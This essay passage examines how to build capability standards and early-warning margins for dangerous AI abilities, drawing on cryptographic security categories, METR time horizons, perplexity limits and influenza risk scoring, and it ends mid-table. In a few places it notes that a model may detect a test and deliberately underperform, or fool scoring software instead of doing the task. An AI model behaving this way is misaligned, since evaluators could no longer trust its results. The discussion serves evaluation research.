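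Writing the definition first gave researchers a fixed target for their methods. A committee can do the same for an AI capability if it names a definite quantity, requires every result to be reported with the method used, and pays for methods and reference specimens from the start. Early funding matters because eleven years would be far too long for a capability that models may acquire within two. The committee should also check separately how reliably a quick test rules a capability out and how reliably it rules one in.

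### Ciphers for a machine nobody had built

A large quantum computer could break the public-key ciphers that protect most internet traffic. In December 2016 NIST asked cryptographers to submit replacements. It had to specify how strong they should be, although nobody knew how fast, large or expensive such a computer would be, or what new attacks people might discover.

NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* avoids a precise forecast by setting five categories, each tied to a familiar problem. Three of the problems are to break AES, a widely used cipher, by trying every possible key, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. The other two concern hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. The problem there is to find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. A new cipher belongs in a category if every attack on it takes at least as much computing as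 that category's problem.

The table gives NIST's estimates of that effort in gates, the basic operations of a computer. The quantum figures depend on circuit depth, the number of operations a computer must perform in sequence.

| Category | Reference problem | Ordinary gates | Quantum gates, depth limit 2⁴⁰ | Quantum gates, depth limit 2⁶⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a 128-bit AES key | 2¹⁴³ | 2¹³⁰ | 2¹⁰⁶ |
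| 2 | Find a collision in a 256-bit hash | 2¹⁴⁶ | Not given | Not given |
| 3 | Find a 192-bit AES key | 2²⁰⁷ | 2¹⁹³ | 2¹⁶⁹ |
| 4 | Find a collision in a 384-bit hash | 2²¹⁰ | Not given | Not given |
| 5 | Find a 256-bit AES key | 2²⁷² | 2²⁵⁸ | 2²³⁴ |

Depth matters because of Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method. To find one key among *N*, an ordinary computer may need *N* trials, while Grover's algorithm needs only about √*N* steps. For a 128-bit key, that reduces 2¹²⁸ trials to 2⁶⁴ steps. But the steps must run in sequence, so a computer that can run only *D* steps can search only *D*² keys. The attacker then needs *N*/*D*² computers running *D* steps each, or *N*/*D* steps in total, so halving the permitted depth doubles the work. NIST's estimate for 128-bit AES has the same form, 2¹⁷⁰ divided by the depth limit. The exponent is larger because it includes the gates needed to try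 each key.

NIST chose its depth limits on physical grounds. The lowest, 2⁴⁰ gates, is about how many the quantum computers then envisioned could perform in sequence in a year. The next, 2⁶⁴, is about how many ordinary computers could perform in sequence in a decade. The highest, 2⁹⁶, is roughly how many a computer with atom-sized components and signals moving at the speed of light could perform in a thousand years. NIST warns that its formula may underestimate the strength of AES at very high limits.

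Because NIST defines strength by comparison, it does not have to predict when anyone will build the machine. If quantum gates come to need a thousandth of the resources, AES and the new cipher both become easier to attack, and the comparison may still hold. NIST also asked designers to offer at least one version above category 3 to guard against surprises.

The comparison was hard to apply because it requires a common measure of effort. In *Update on category 1 security*, Perlner (2020) wrote on behalf of NIST's team that it was not yet sure which versions of one leading family of ciphers met category 1. The attacks on those ciphers need enormous amounts of memory, which a count of gates does not include. To give a sense of scale, the team estimated that 2¹⁴³ operations would cost about 2⁶⁴ dollars and use roughly as much energy as solar panels covering the whole Earth could collect in 500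 years.

In the replies, Kirk Fleming showed how much the treatment of memory mattered. For one version of the Classic McEliece cipher, a particular attack took about 2²⁵³ operations if memory use was ignored, and the equivalent of 2²⁸⁰ if the cost of using memory rose with the square root of its size. The floor for category 5 is 2²⁷², so the attack put the cipher below the floor under the first assumption and above it under the second. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained that four years into the project NIST still had no "clear, stable definitions of the metrics" behind its categories. Perlner defended NIST's estimates, but he had already conceded that the simple cost models could overestimate or underestimate the real cost of an attack.

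Readers later found a smaller drafting failure. In *security category reference* (Hallam-Baker, 2024), one reader said he could not find the security categories in a cited NIST document, and another directed him to the 2016 call for proposals.

An AI committee can borrow the method when it has no absolute scale. It can require that a task be at least as hard as a public, well-studied one, and limit the time and computing power a system may use on it. The committee should also define in the standard how to add up different kinds of resources, such as computing power and expert help, before any developer's product depends on the answer.

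### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Silver always melts at the same temperature, so later experimenters could find out how far off Wedgwood had been. AI testers have few such fixed points. Once developers withdraw an old model, nobody can measure it again. Testers usually compare models with skilled people instead, but those people's tools keep improving, so each comparison holds only for a stated date.

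The physical cases also had a theory behind them. Seismologists could replace Richter's scale because they understood what happens when a fault slips. Nobody has a comparable account of what makes a model good at hacking. In cryptography, experts argued for years about how to compare AES with other ciphers, even though AES has an exact, public mathematical definition. A task such as breaking into a copy of a network is defined much less exactly.

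The nanomaterial definition is the closest of the four to a capability standard, because it set a conventional cutoff for a varied group of materials and different methods gave different results. But every particle had a size to measure, whereas two hacking tests may disagree either because one is faulty or because "hacking ability" is several abilities that do not improve together.

Finally, a language model may recognise from a task's wording that it is being tested and perform differently than it would in real use, whereas clay shrinks by the same amount whether or not anyone intends to read the gauge. A developer can also train the model on tasks similar to those in the test, which may raise its score more than its ability. Either effect can distort several tests in the same direction. Agreement between the platinum, water and air methods was convincing because each method had different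 sources of error. If a model holds back whenever it recognises a test, three unrelated tests may all give the same low score, and their agreement would not be evidence that the model lacks the capability.

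## Building a scale and a warning margin for AI

A scale that will outlast current AI systems needs tasks that no system can do yet, and its writers need some idea of how hard those tasks are. They can estimate this from how long the tasks take people, who can already do most of them. A task that takes a skilled person a month is probably harder for an AI system than one that takes ten minutes. The best-known scale of this kind is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, with length measured as the time skilled people need.

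### Hard tests that did not last

Test writers have often tried to stay ahead of AI systems simply by asking very hard questions. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives two examples. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions whose answers people cannot find with a search engine. It came out in 2023, and models reached human level within a year. LAB-Bench, a test of biology skills, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75 per cent on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts with internet access. OpenAI used both tests to judge its models' biological abilities, and Anthropic used GPQA.

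Newer tests have not lasted longer. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its puzzles and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent that month on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted to OpenAI's models. If an ISO committee had begun turning ARC-AGI-3 into a standard on launch day, publication would still have been at least ten months away in November.

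Such tests quickly become too easy partly because their questions are all about equally hard, so once models can answer a few of them, they can soon answer most. A longer-lasting scale has to include easy tasks, very hard ones and many in between.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons.

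The scale starts with more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is correct. The task must also be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in 2, 4 and 8 hours, the length is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4 hours. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

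Next, the AI system attempts each task six times, for about a thousand runs in total. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating, such as a program that fools the scoring software without doing the work. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 per cent on short tasks to near zero on long ones. One way to write it is

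success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the length of the task and *k* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half, so *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes 80 per cent.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises METR's figures for the best public models in early 2026. The 50 per cent horizon was about 12 hours (interval 5 to 61 hours), and the 80 per cent horizon was about an hour and a half (interval 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). A curve through these two points has a *k* of ⅔. It gives a success rate of 15 per cent on tasks of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and reaches 99 per cent only for tasks of about 44 seconds. METR does not report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could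 spoil the result.

The choice of success rate matters for dangerous tasks because attackers can try again. If each attempt at a month-long intrusion had an independent 15 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker about an 80 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts therefore help less than they would if they were independent, but a system may still become dangerous well before its 50 per cent horizon reaches the length of the dangerous task.

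### How far to trust the latest figures

METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks for this update. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

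METR needed them because, as it wrote in January (METR, 2026), even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a model of that period, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval was wide because the set had few very long tasks, and the times humans take on them were more often guesses. METR later added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

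Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to time. Suppose METR wanted twenty tasks of 160 hours, each timed by three people. This would take 9,600 hours, or about five years of skilled labour, and cost nearly a million dollars at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. Anyone who gives up after three weeks costs almost as much as someone who finishes, but provides no completion time.

The method of analysis also affects the measured horizons. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, with less effect on older ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data without treating the human times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3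 either way. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A committee can thus rely more on the trend than on any single horizon, although the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which only METR has the data to check.

Others doubt that the numbers describe real work at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and that AI systems do much worse when people judge the work as a whole.

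For a safety standard, an overestimate is less dangerous than an underestimate because it triggers the warning early. But a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate, which is a long time to keep expensive safeguards on a harmless product. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The intrusion committee would therefore need its own tasks, with penetration testers timed on them and a security team doing part of the scoring.

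### Putting different tests on one scale

When a committee replaces old tasks with harder ones, it needs a way to compare new scores with old ones. Examination boards have the same problem with different papers, and many use item response theory. It gives each person, or here each model, an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b*. The chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

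where *a*, the discrimination, measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. METR's curve is a version of this formula in which the difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the human time.

In an invented example, two tests each consist of equally hard questions with *a* equal to 1, and the old test's difficulty is set at 0. One model scores 82 per cent on the old test and 18 per cent on the new one. By the formula, its ability is 1.5 units above the old test's difficulty and 1.5 units below the new test's, so the new test is 3 units harder. A later model takes only the new test and scores 73 per cent, which puts its ability 1 unit above that test's difficulty and 4 units above the old test's. The formula predicts that it would score 98 per cent on the old test. The committee can now compare it with a model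 from years ago that took only the old test.

The link between the two tests depends on the middling model, which scored well away from 0 and 100 per cent on both. Furnace thermometers needed the same kind of overlap. If the committee waits to introduce the new test until every model scores 99 per cent on the old one, it can no longer link the two accurately.

The research group Epoch AI uses this method to combine many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a model can receive a score without being tested on every benchmark. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. The rate for other models was 6 points a year.

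Item response theory alone cannot estimate how hard a test is when every current model scores zero on it, because any sufficiently high difficulty fits the data. The time people take can provide an estimate, if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for AI hardly changed with length. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

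This matters for warning because nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch among tasks too long for current models. If there is one between week-long and month-long tasks, models may cross it in a few weeks.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more generally that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of ability, the way one degree Celsius is always the same amount of warmth. This is a good reason not to call one model twice as capable as another. But a warning system only has to put models in the right order and predict roughly how many months separate one level from another.

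### Limits by perplexity

Another way to avoid running out of tasks is to measure how well a model predicts text, which every language model learns to do in pretraining, the first stage of training. Perplexity measures this on text the model has not seen. Suppose a model gave the four words that came next in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss.

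In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The suggested measure comes from OpenAI's chief scientist. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and offers OpenAI's own measurements as a first step towards shared limits.

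Perplexity can show a change in the pace of progress without new test questions. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the same unseen text from the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Perplexity gives limited information about what a model can do. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity although they came out almost three years apart. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level.

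Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three problems with using it as a limit. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) includes his figures.

Kaplan's first problem is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems and receive rewards for success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

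He also thinks developers could easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives some real words a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

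Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which he believes is more likely to produce models that behave in ways people didn't intend.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much the first problem matters. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the best models' capability (interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, and a dangerous capability would still arrive under the cap.

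Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as one part of a larger agreement, and Kaplan would track loss alongside other measures. In a capability standard, perplexity would be more useful for deciding when to test than for setting the threshold. For example, the standard could require new intrusion tests whenever a developer's loss falls by a stated amount, even if the next scheduled round is two months away.

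### Setting the alarm early enough

Any scale needs an alarm level set below the level at which a system becomes dangerous, because tests are run only at intervals and safeguards take time to build. The gap between the two levels is the early-warning margin.

Suppose the intrusion committee decides that a system becomes dangerous when its 50 per cent horizon on intrusion tasks reaches 160 hours. Developers test every 3 months and need 6 months to put safeguards in place. (These numbers are invented.) In the worst case, a system scores just below the alarm level on one test. The developer doesn't learn that the level has been passed until the next test 3 months later, and then needs 6 more months for safeguards, so the system's successors can improve for 9 months before the safeguards are in place. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(9/*d*) in that time.

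In general, with tests every *t* months and safeguards that take *r* months,

alarm level = danger level / 2^((*t* + *r*)/*d*)

Cotra writes that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The alarm should be set at 66 hours for that rate, or at 28 hours for the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. The table gives the alarm level for both rates and for a rate twice as fast as the latest, which is possible if AI keeps speeding up AI research.

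| Doubling time | Tests every 3 months, safeguards take 6 | Tests every month, safeguards take 6 | Tests every 3 months, safeguards ready in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 66 hours | 80 hours | 119 hours |
| 3.6 months | 28 hours | 42 hours | 90 hours |
| 1.8 months | 5 hours | 11 hours | 50 hours |

Preparing the safeguards in advance helps more than testing more often, because building them takes six of the nine months. The best models already have a general software horizon of about 40 hours. If their intrusion horizon were the same, it would already have passed the 28-hour alarm level, and two more doublings would bring it to 160 hours in about seven months.

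Overestimating *d* is more dangerous than underestimating it. Suppose the committee assumes 7 months and sets the alarm at 66 hours, but the true figure is 3.6 months. A system then goes from the alarm level to the danger level in 4.6 months. Up to 3 of those months may pass before the next test, which can leave less than 2 months for safeguards that take 6. If the committee instead assumes 3.6 months and the true figure is 7, the safeguards are ready at least eight months too soon, which costs money and annoys customers but does not help anyone break into a hospital.

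The formula also treats the measured horizon as exact. If the measurement could be too low by a factor of 2.3, as in ErnestScribbler's analysis, the committee should divide the alarm level by 2.3 as well, lowering it from 28 hours to about 12. A simpler rule is to sound the alarm when the upper end of the interval around the estimate reaches 28 hours. Under this rule, the alarm would have sounded for Claude Opus 4.6, whose central estimate was 12 hours but whose interval extended to 66.

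### Why Anthropic dropped its buffer

Anthropic's first safety policy had a margin of this kind, but measured it in effective compute instead of months. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. To design such a test, Anthropic had to predict what a model could do with that increase.

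When Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, it said that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It added that capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, but that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

The same revision lengthened the interval between tests from 3 months to 6 so that testers would not have to rush elicitation. By the formula above, with a doubling time of 3.6 months and safeguards that take 6 months, this would lower the alarm level from 28 hours to 16. Careful testing may justify the longer interval, but a policy that lengthens it should also widen the margin.

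A margin in computing power would be even harder to use now. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far fewer. When better methods account for so much of the progress, adjusting for them becomes the main and least certain part of the calculation. A margin in months avoids that adjustment but depends on a forecast of how fast capabilities will improve.

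### How good the forecasts have been

METR's 2025 paper compared several curves for the growth of time horizons and found that steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line. Horizons kept doubling, but faster. Cotra calculated that the 2019 to 2025 rate implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January 2026 she raised her forecast to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March she thought that forecast much too conservative, and by November the best models had reached about a working week. After one year, the long-run trend was too low by a factor of about two.

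Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the pace of progress by fitting curves to past results on four measures and checking how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Someone who fitted a straight line before those models appeared would have seen no sign of the change in the data.

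Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the general public missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

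These forecasts all cover a period in which progress sped up, so they don't prove that forecasters will always be too slow. But most of the recent errors would make an alarm late. A committee should therefore base *d* on the last year or so instead of the long-run average, estimate it again after each round of tests, and lower the alarm level whenever *d* falls. It should not leave the estimate to company leaders, even though they had the best record in Todd's comparison, because it regulates them.

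### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

The margin formula assumes steady growth, but some abilities have seemed to appear suddenly, with scores near zero for several generations of models and then high for the next. If a dangerous ability appeared that way, no margin would be wide enough.

The jump often comes from the scoring, as Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose an intrusion has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step half the time completes the intrusion about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 per cent per step it completes 11 per cent of intrusions, and at 95 per cent it completes 60 per cent. Someone who counts only complete intrusions sees almost nothing and then a leap. Scoring each step shows the improvement earlier and gives a warning while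 complete intrusions are still rare.

The committee should therefore score each step, but this helps only if it has listed the right steps. The voice system that phones the help desk would skip most of them, and would look harmless until it succeeded. The danger also depends on whether a system can complete the whole task. An increase from 80 to 95 per cent in the success rate on each step looks small on a chart, but it makes complete intrusions more than five times as common. The committee has to decide what success rate on the whole task would be dangerous, then use it to work out the alarm level for the steps.

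Finer scoring also does not help when scores rise without a change to the model itself. GPT-6.2 Astra went from 70.3 to 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with a different setup, and someone could make a similar improvement to a model's tools the week after a safety test. An ability that grows smoothly with training can still jump between releases if a developer trains a much stronger model in one step. A standard that requires tests only every three months would miss these jumps, so the standard should also require tests during large training runs and after any major change to a model's tools.

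## How biosecurity tests for pathogens that do not exist yet

A warning margin for AI depends on a trend in past scores. Officials preparing for the next pandemic have no such trend, because the virus that will cause it may not exist yet. They still have to decide which vaccines to stockpile, which experiments to review and which synthetic DNA orders to block.

Biosecurity uses four methods to prepare for pathogens that do not exist yet. Experts score animal viruses for their potential to cause a pandemic. Regulators approve most of a vaccine using a stand-in strain before the real one appears. Funding agencies give extra review to experiments that they expect to produce a dangerous pathogen. Testers check whether DNA-screening software catches altered versions of dangerous sequences. For AI, the vaccine approval process is the best model for organising a standard, and the software challenge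 is the best model for checking a test. Expert scores are mainly useful for deciding which capability to work on first. Rules based on an experiment's expected results need numbers that the American rules have lacked.

### Scoring animal viruses

Before 2009, flu specialists were mostly watching H5N1, a bird flu, but that year's pandemic came from H1N1. *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* explains that this exposed the need for a standard way to compare viruses. In 2010 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) began developing its Influenza Risk Assessment Tool, which is used to answer two questions about flu viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. The *emergence* question is how likely a virus is to become able to spread steadily from person to person, and the *impact* question is how much harm it would then do.

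*Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) describes how the CDC built the tool. Specialists met in 2011 and agreed on ten criteria, each of which had to measure something the others did not. Each criterion has written definitions of low, moderate and high risk. On drug treatment, for example, a virus scores 1 to 3 if it shows no relevant resistance to any approved drug, and 8 to 10 if it resists any drug in the main class.

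The specialists did not have to agree on weights, only on the order of importance. A formula then converted each place in the order into a weight. With *K* criteria, the one in place *k* gets

weight = (1/*k* + 1/(*k*+1) + … + 1/*K*) / *K*

The weights are the average of all sets of weights that fit the order of the criteria, so the first of ten criteria gets 0.2929 and the last gets 0.01. This method makes it harder for specialists to inflate the importance of their own field. For emergence, 27 of the 29 specialists called human infections the most important criterion. For impact, disease severity came first.

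CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) Virus Report* (2024) applies the method to an H5N1 virus from a person in Texas who caught it during an outbreak in dairy cattle. Specialists from six federal bodies each scored up to five criteria in their own fields. The table gives their average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Criterion | Score | Weight for emergence | Weight for impact |
|---|---|---|---|
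| Human infections so far | 4.75 | 0.2929 | 0.1429 |
| Spread between laboratory animals | 7.00 | 0.1929 | 0.0336 |
| Ability to attach to human cells | 3.00 | 0.1429 | 0.0646 |
| Lack of immunity among people | 9.14 | 0.1096 | 0.1929 |
| Infections in animals | 7.00 | 0.0846 | 0.0100 |
| Genetic signs of danger | 6.50 | 0.0646 | 0.0479 |
| Poor match with existing vaccines | 4.71 | 0.0479 | 0.0846 |
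| Geographical range in animals | 6.17 | 0.0336 | 0.0211 |
| Severity of disease | 6.71 | 0.0211 | 0.2929 |
| Resistance to drugs | 3.40 | 0.0100 | 0.1096 |

Human infections add 4.75 × 0.2929, or 1.39, to the emergence score. Adding up all ten products gives 5.79 for emergence and 6.12 for impact. Both are in the moderate band, which runs from 4.0 to 7.9.

The tool also has a method for handling missing evidence, so that a missing result is not treated as a sign of low risk. In the spring of 2013 a bird flu called H7N9 began infecting people in China, and the CDC scored it in April, before any laboratory had results on its spread between animals. Burke and Trock (2018), in *Use of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool for Prepandemic Preparedness*, explain that the CDC calculated the emergence score three times. It came to 5.2 if the missing criterion scored 1, to 6.4 if it scored 7, the best guess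 from related evidence, and to 7.0 if it scored 10. The animal results arrived a month later, and the virus scored 6.4.

### How the scores have held up

The scores change with new evidence. H3N2v, a pig flu, scored 6.5 for emergence in 2011, after 12 people had caught it. Another 309 people caught it in 2012, but its score fell to 6.1, mainly because blood tests showed that many adults already had some immunity.

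Nobody can yet tell whether the scores predict pandemics. *Viral factors in influenza pandemic risk assessment* (Lipsitch, Barclay and colleagues, 2016) counts only four flu pandemics in the previous hundred years, and nobody had detected a close animal precursor of any of them beforehand. The CDC has an example for the low end of its scale, a duck virus that scored 2.3 for emergence, but it has never been able to score a virus just before that virus caused a pandemic.

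Lipsitch and colleagues add that even perfect information about a virus might only distinguish a yearly pandemic risk of 0.1 per cent from one below 0.01 per cent. If each of the 25 viruses on the CDC's 2024 chart had a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of ten years without a pandemic from any of them would be 78 per cent. At 0.01 per cent each, it would be 98 per cent. A decade without a pandemic is therefore poor evidence about which figure is right.

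CDC's *H5 Bird Flu Update* (2026) lists 75 human cases of H5 bird flu in the United States between 2024 and 23 November 2026, with three deaths and no known spread between people. These figures are consistent with the Texas virus's emergence score of 5.79, but they would also be consistent with a 4 or an 8. The CDC has since scored two related viruses at 5.59 and 5.21. CIDRAP's *CDC review of two more US H5N1 viruses similar to earlier assessments* reports that the agency considers the scores similar because the experts' ranges overlap.

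CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* states that the tool cannot predict the next pandemic and is meant to help set priorities. Its scores are one input among several. After the CDC compared ten groups of H5N1 viruses, the US government chose one for its vaccine stockpile that had scored 5.61, although another had scored 5.99. Production deadlines, contracts and the availability of vaccine strains also mattered.

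A standards committee could use the same method to decide which AI capability to work on first. Suppose it ranks three criteria in this order: severity of the harm, closeness of current models to the capability, and weakness of existing defences. The formula gives them weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. With invented scores of 6, 9 and 5, network intrusion totals 6.7. Help with new biological weapons, with invented scores of 10, 5 and 8, totals 8.4 and comes first. But if the committee ranks closeness above severity, intrusion comes first, with 7.7 to 6.7. The committee should therefore publish its ranking of the criteria before anyone scores a capability.

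The method is much less suitable for deciding whether a particular AI system is dangerous. Adding scores lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another, even when both are necessary. Virologists believe that a flu virus must be able to attach to human cells to cause a pandemic, yet the lowest possible score for this would have reduced the Texas virus's total by only 0.29. Likewise, an AI system that can't get into a network could still receive a moderate total for what it could do once inside. Virologists can also learn which steps are necessary from past pandemics, while the committee has no past cases to study.

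### Vaccines for a stand-in strain

Scores help officials choose what to prepare for, but a vaccine takes time to develop and test. Researchers shorten that time by studying one member of a virus family, called a prototype pathogen, in depth so that the results will apply to its relatives, including undiscovered ones. For the World Health Organization's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), expert groups reviewed whole families of pathogens and the gaps in what scientists know about each.

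This kind of research helped in 2020. Scientists had already worked on vaccines against MERS, another coronavirus disease, and used what they had learned to design a vaccine against COVID-19. The first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome. But the next dangerous virus may belong to a family that nobody has studied closely, or may differ from the prototype in a way that matters.

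The European Medicines Agency (EMA) built the idea into its rules for flu vaccines. Under a draft guideline (EMA, 2008), a manufacturer first develops a mock-up vaccine, using a strain that is not causing a pandemic. H5N1 was suitable because hardly anyone was immune to it, as would be the case with a new pandemic strain. EMA guidance requires the manufacturer to produce the mock-up in the same way as the final vaccine. The manufacturer then submits a core dossier with data on the vaccine's quality, laboratory studies and trials in people, which regulators approve between pandemics. Once the authorities declare a pandemic, the manufacturer swaps in the real strain and submits only the quality data that depend on it, and regulators assess the change on a fast track.

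Regulators authorised the first mock-up vaccines in 2007. The World Health Organization declared an H1N1 pandemic on 11 June 2009, and on 29 September the European Commission authorised H1N1 versions of two mock-up vaccines that had first been approved with an H5N1 strain.

One of the two, Pandemrix, also showed that trials of a mock-up can miss rare side effects. Studies in several European countries later linked it to narcolepsy, a chronic sleep disorder, in children and teenagers. The additional risk was about one case in tens of thousands of vaccinated young people. If 5,000 volunteers take a vaccine and none of them develops a disease, the trial rules out only risks above about 1 in 1,700, at 95 per cent confidence. A trial of the mock-up could easily have missed the problem, even if the H5N1 version carried the same risk. Doctors found it because monitoring continued after the vaccine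 was in use. The core dossier had to include a plan for this monitoring, according to an article published by Tudor Rose.

Tudor Rose reports that some health authorities also considered giving the mock-ups to poultry workers before a pandemic, or stockpiling them for use in its first weeks. The approval allowed use only after the manufacturer had put in the real strain, so the EMA wrote a separate guideline in 2007 for vaccines meant for earlier use.

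The same division would work in a standard for AI capabilities. The table compares the vaccine route with the intrusion test.

| | Mock-up vaccine | Intrusion test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed early | Production method, trial data from the stand-in strain, plan for monitoring side effects | Definition of intrusion, scoring rules, what laboratories must report, safeguards required above the threshold |
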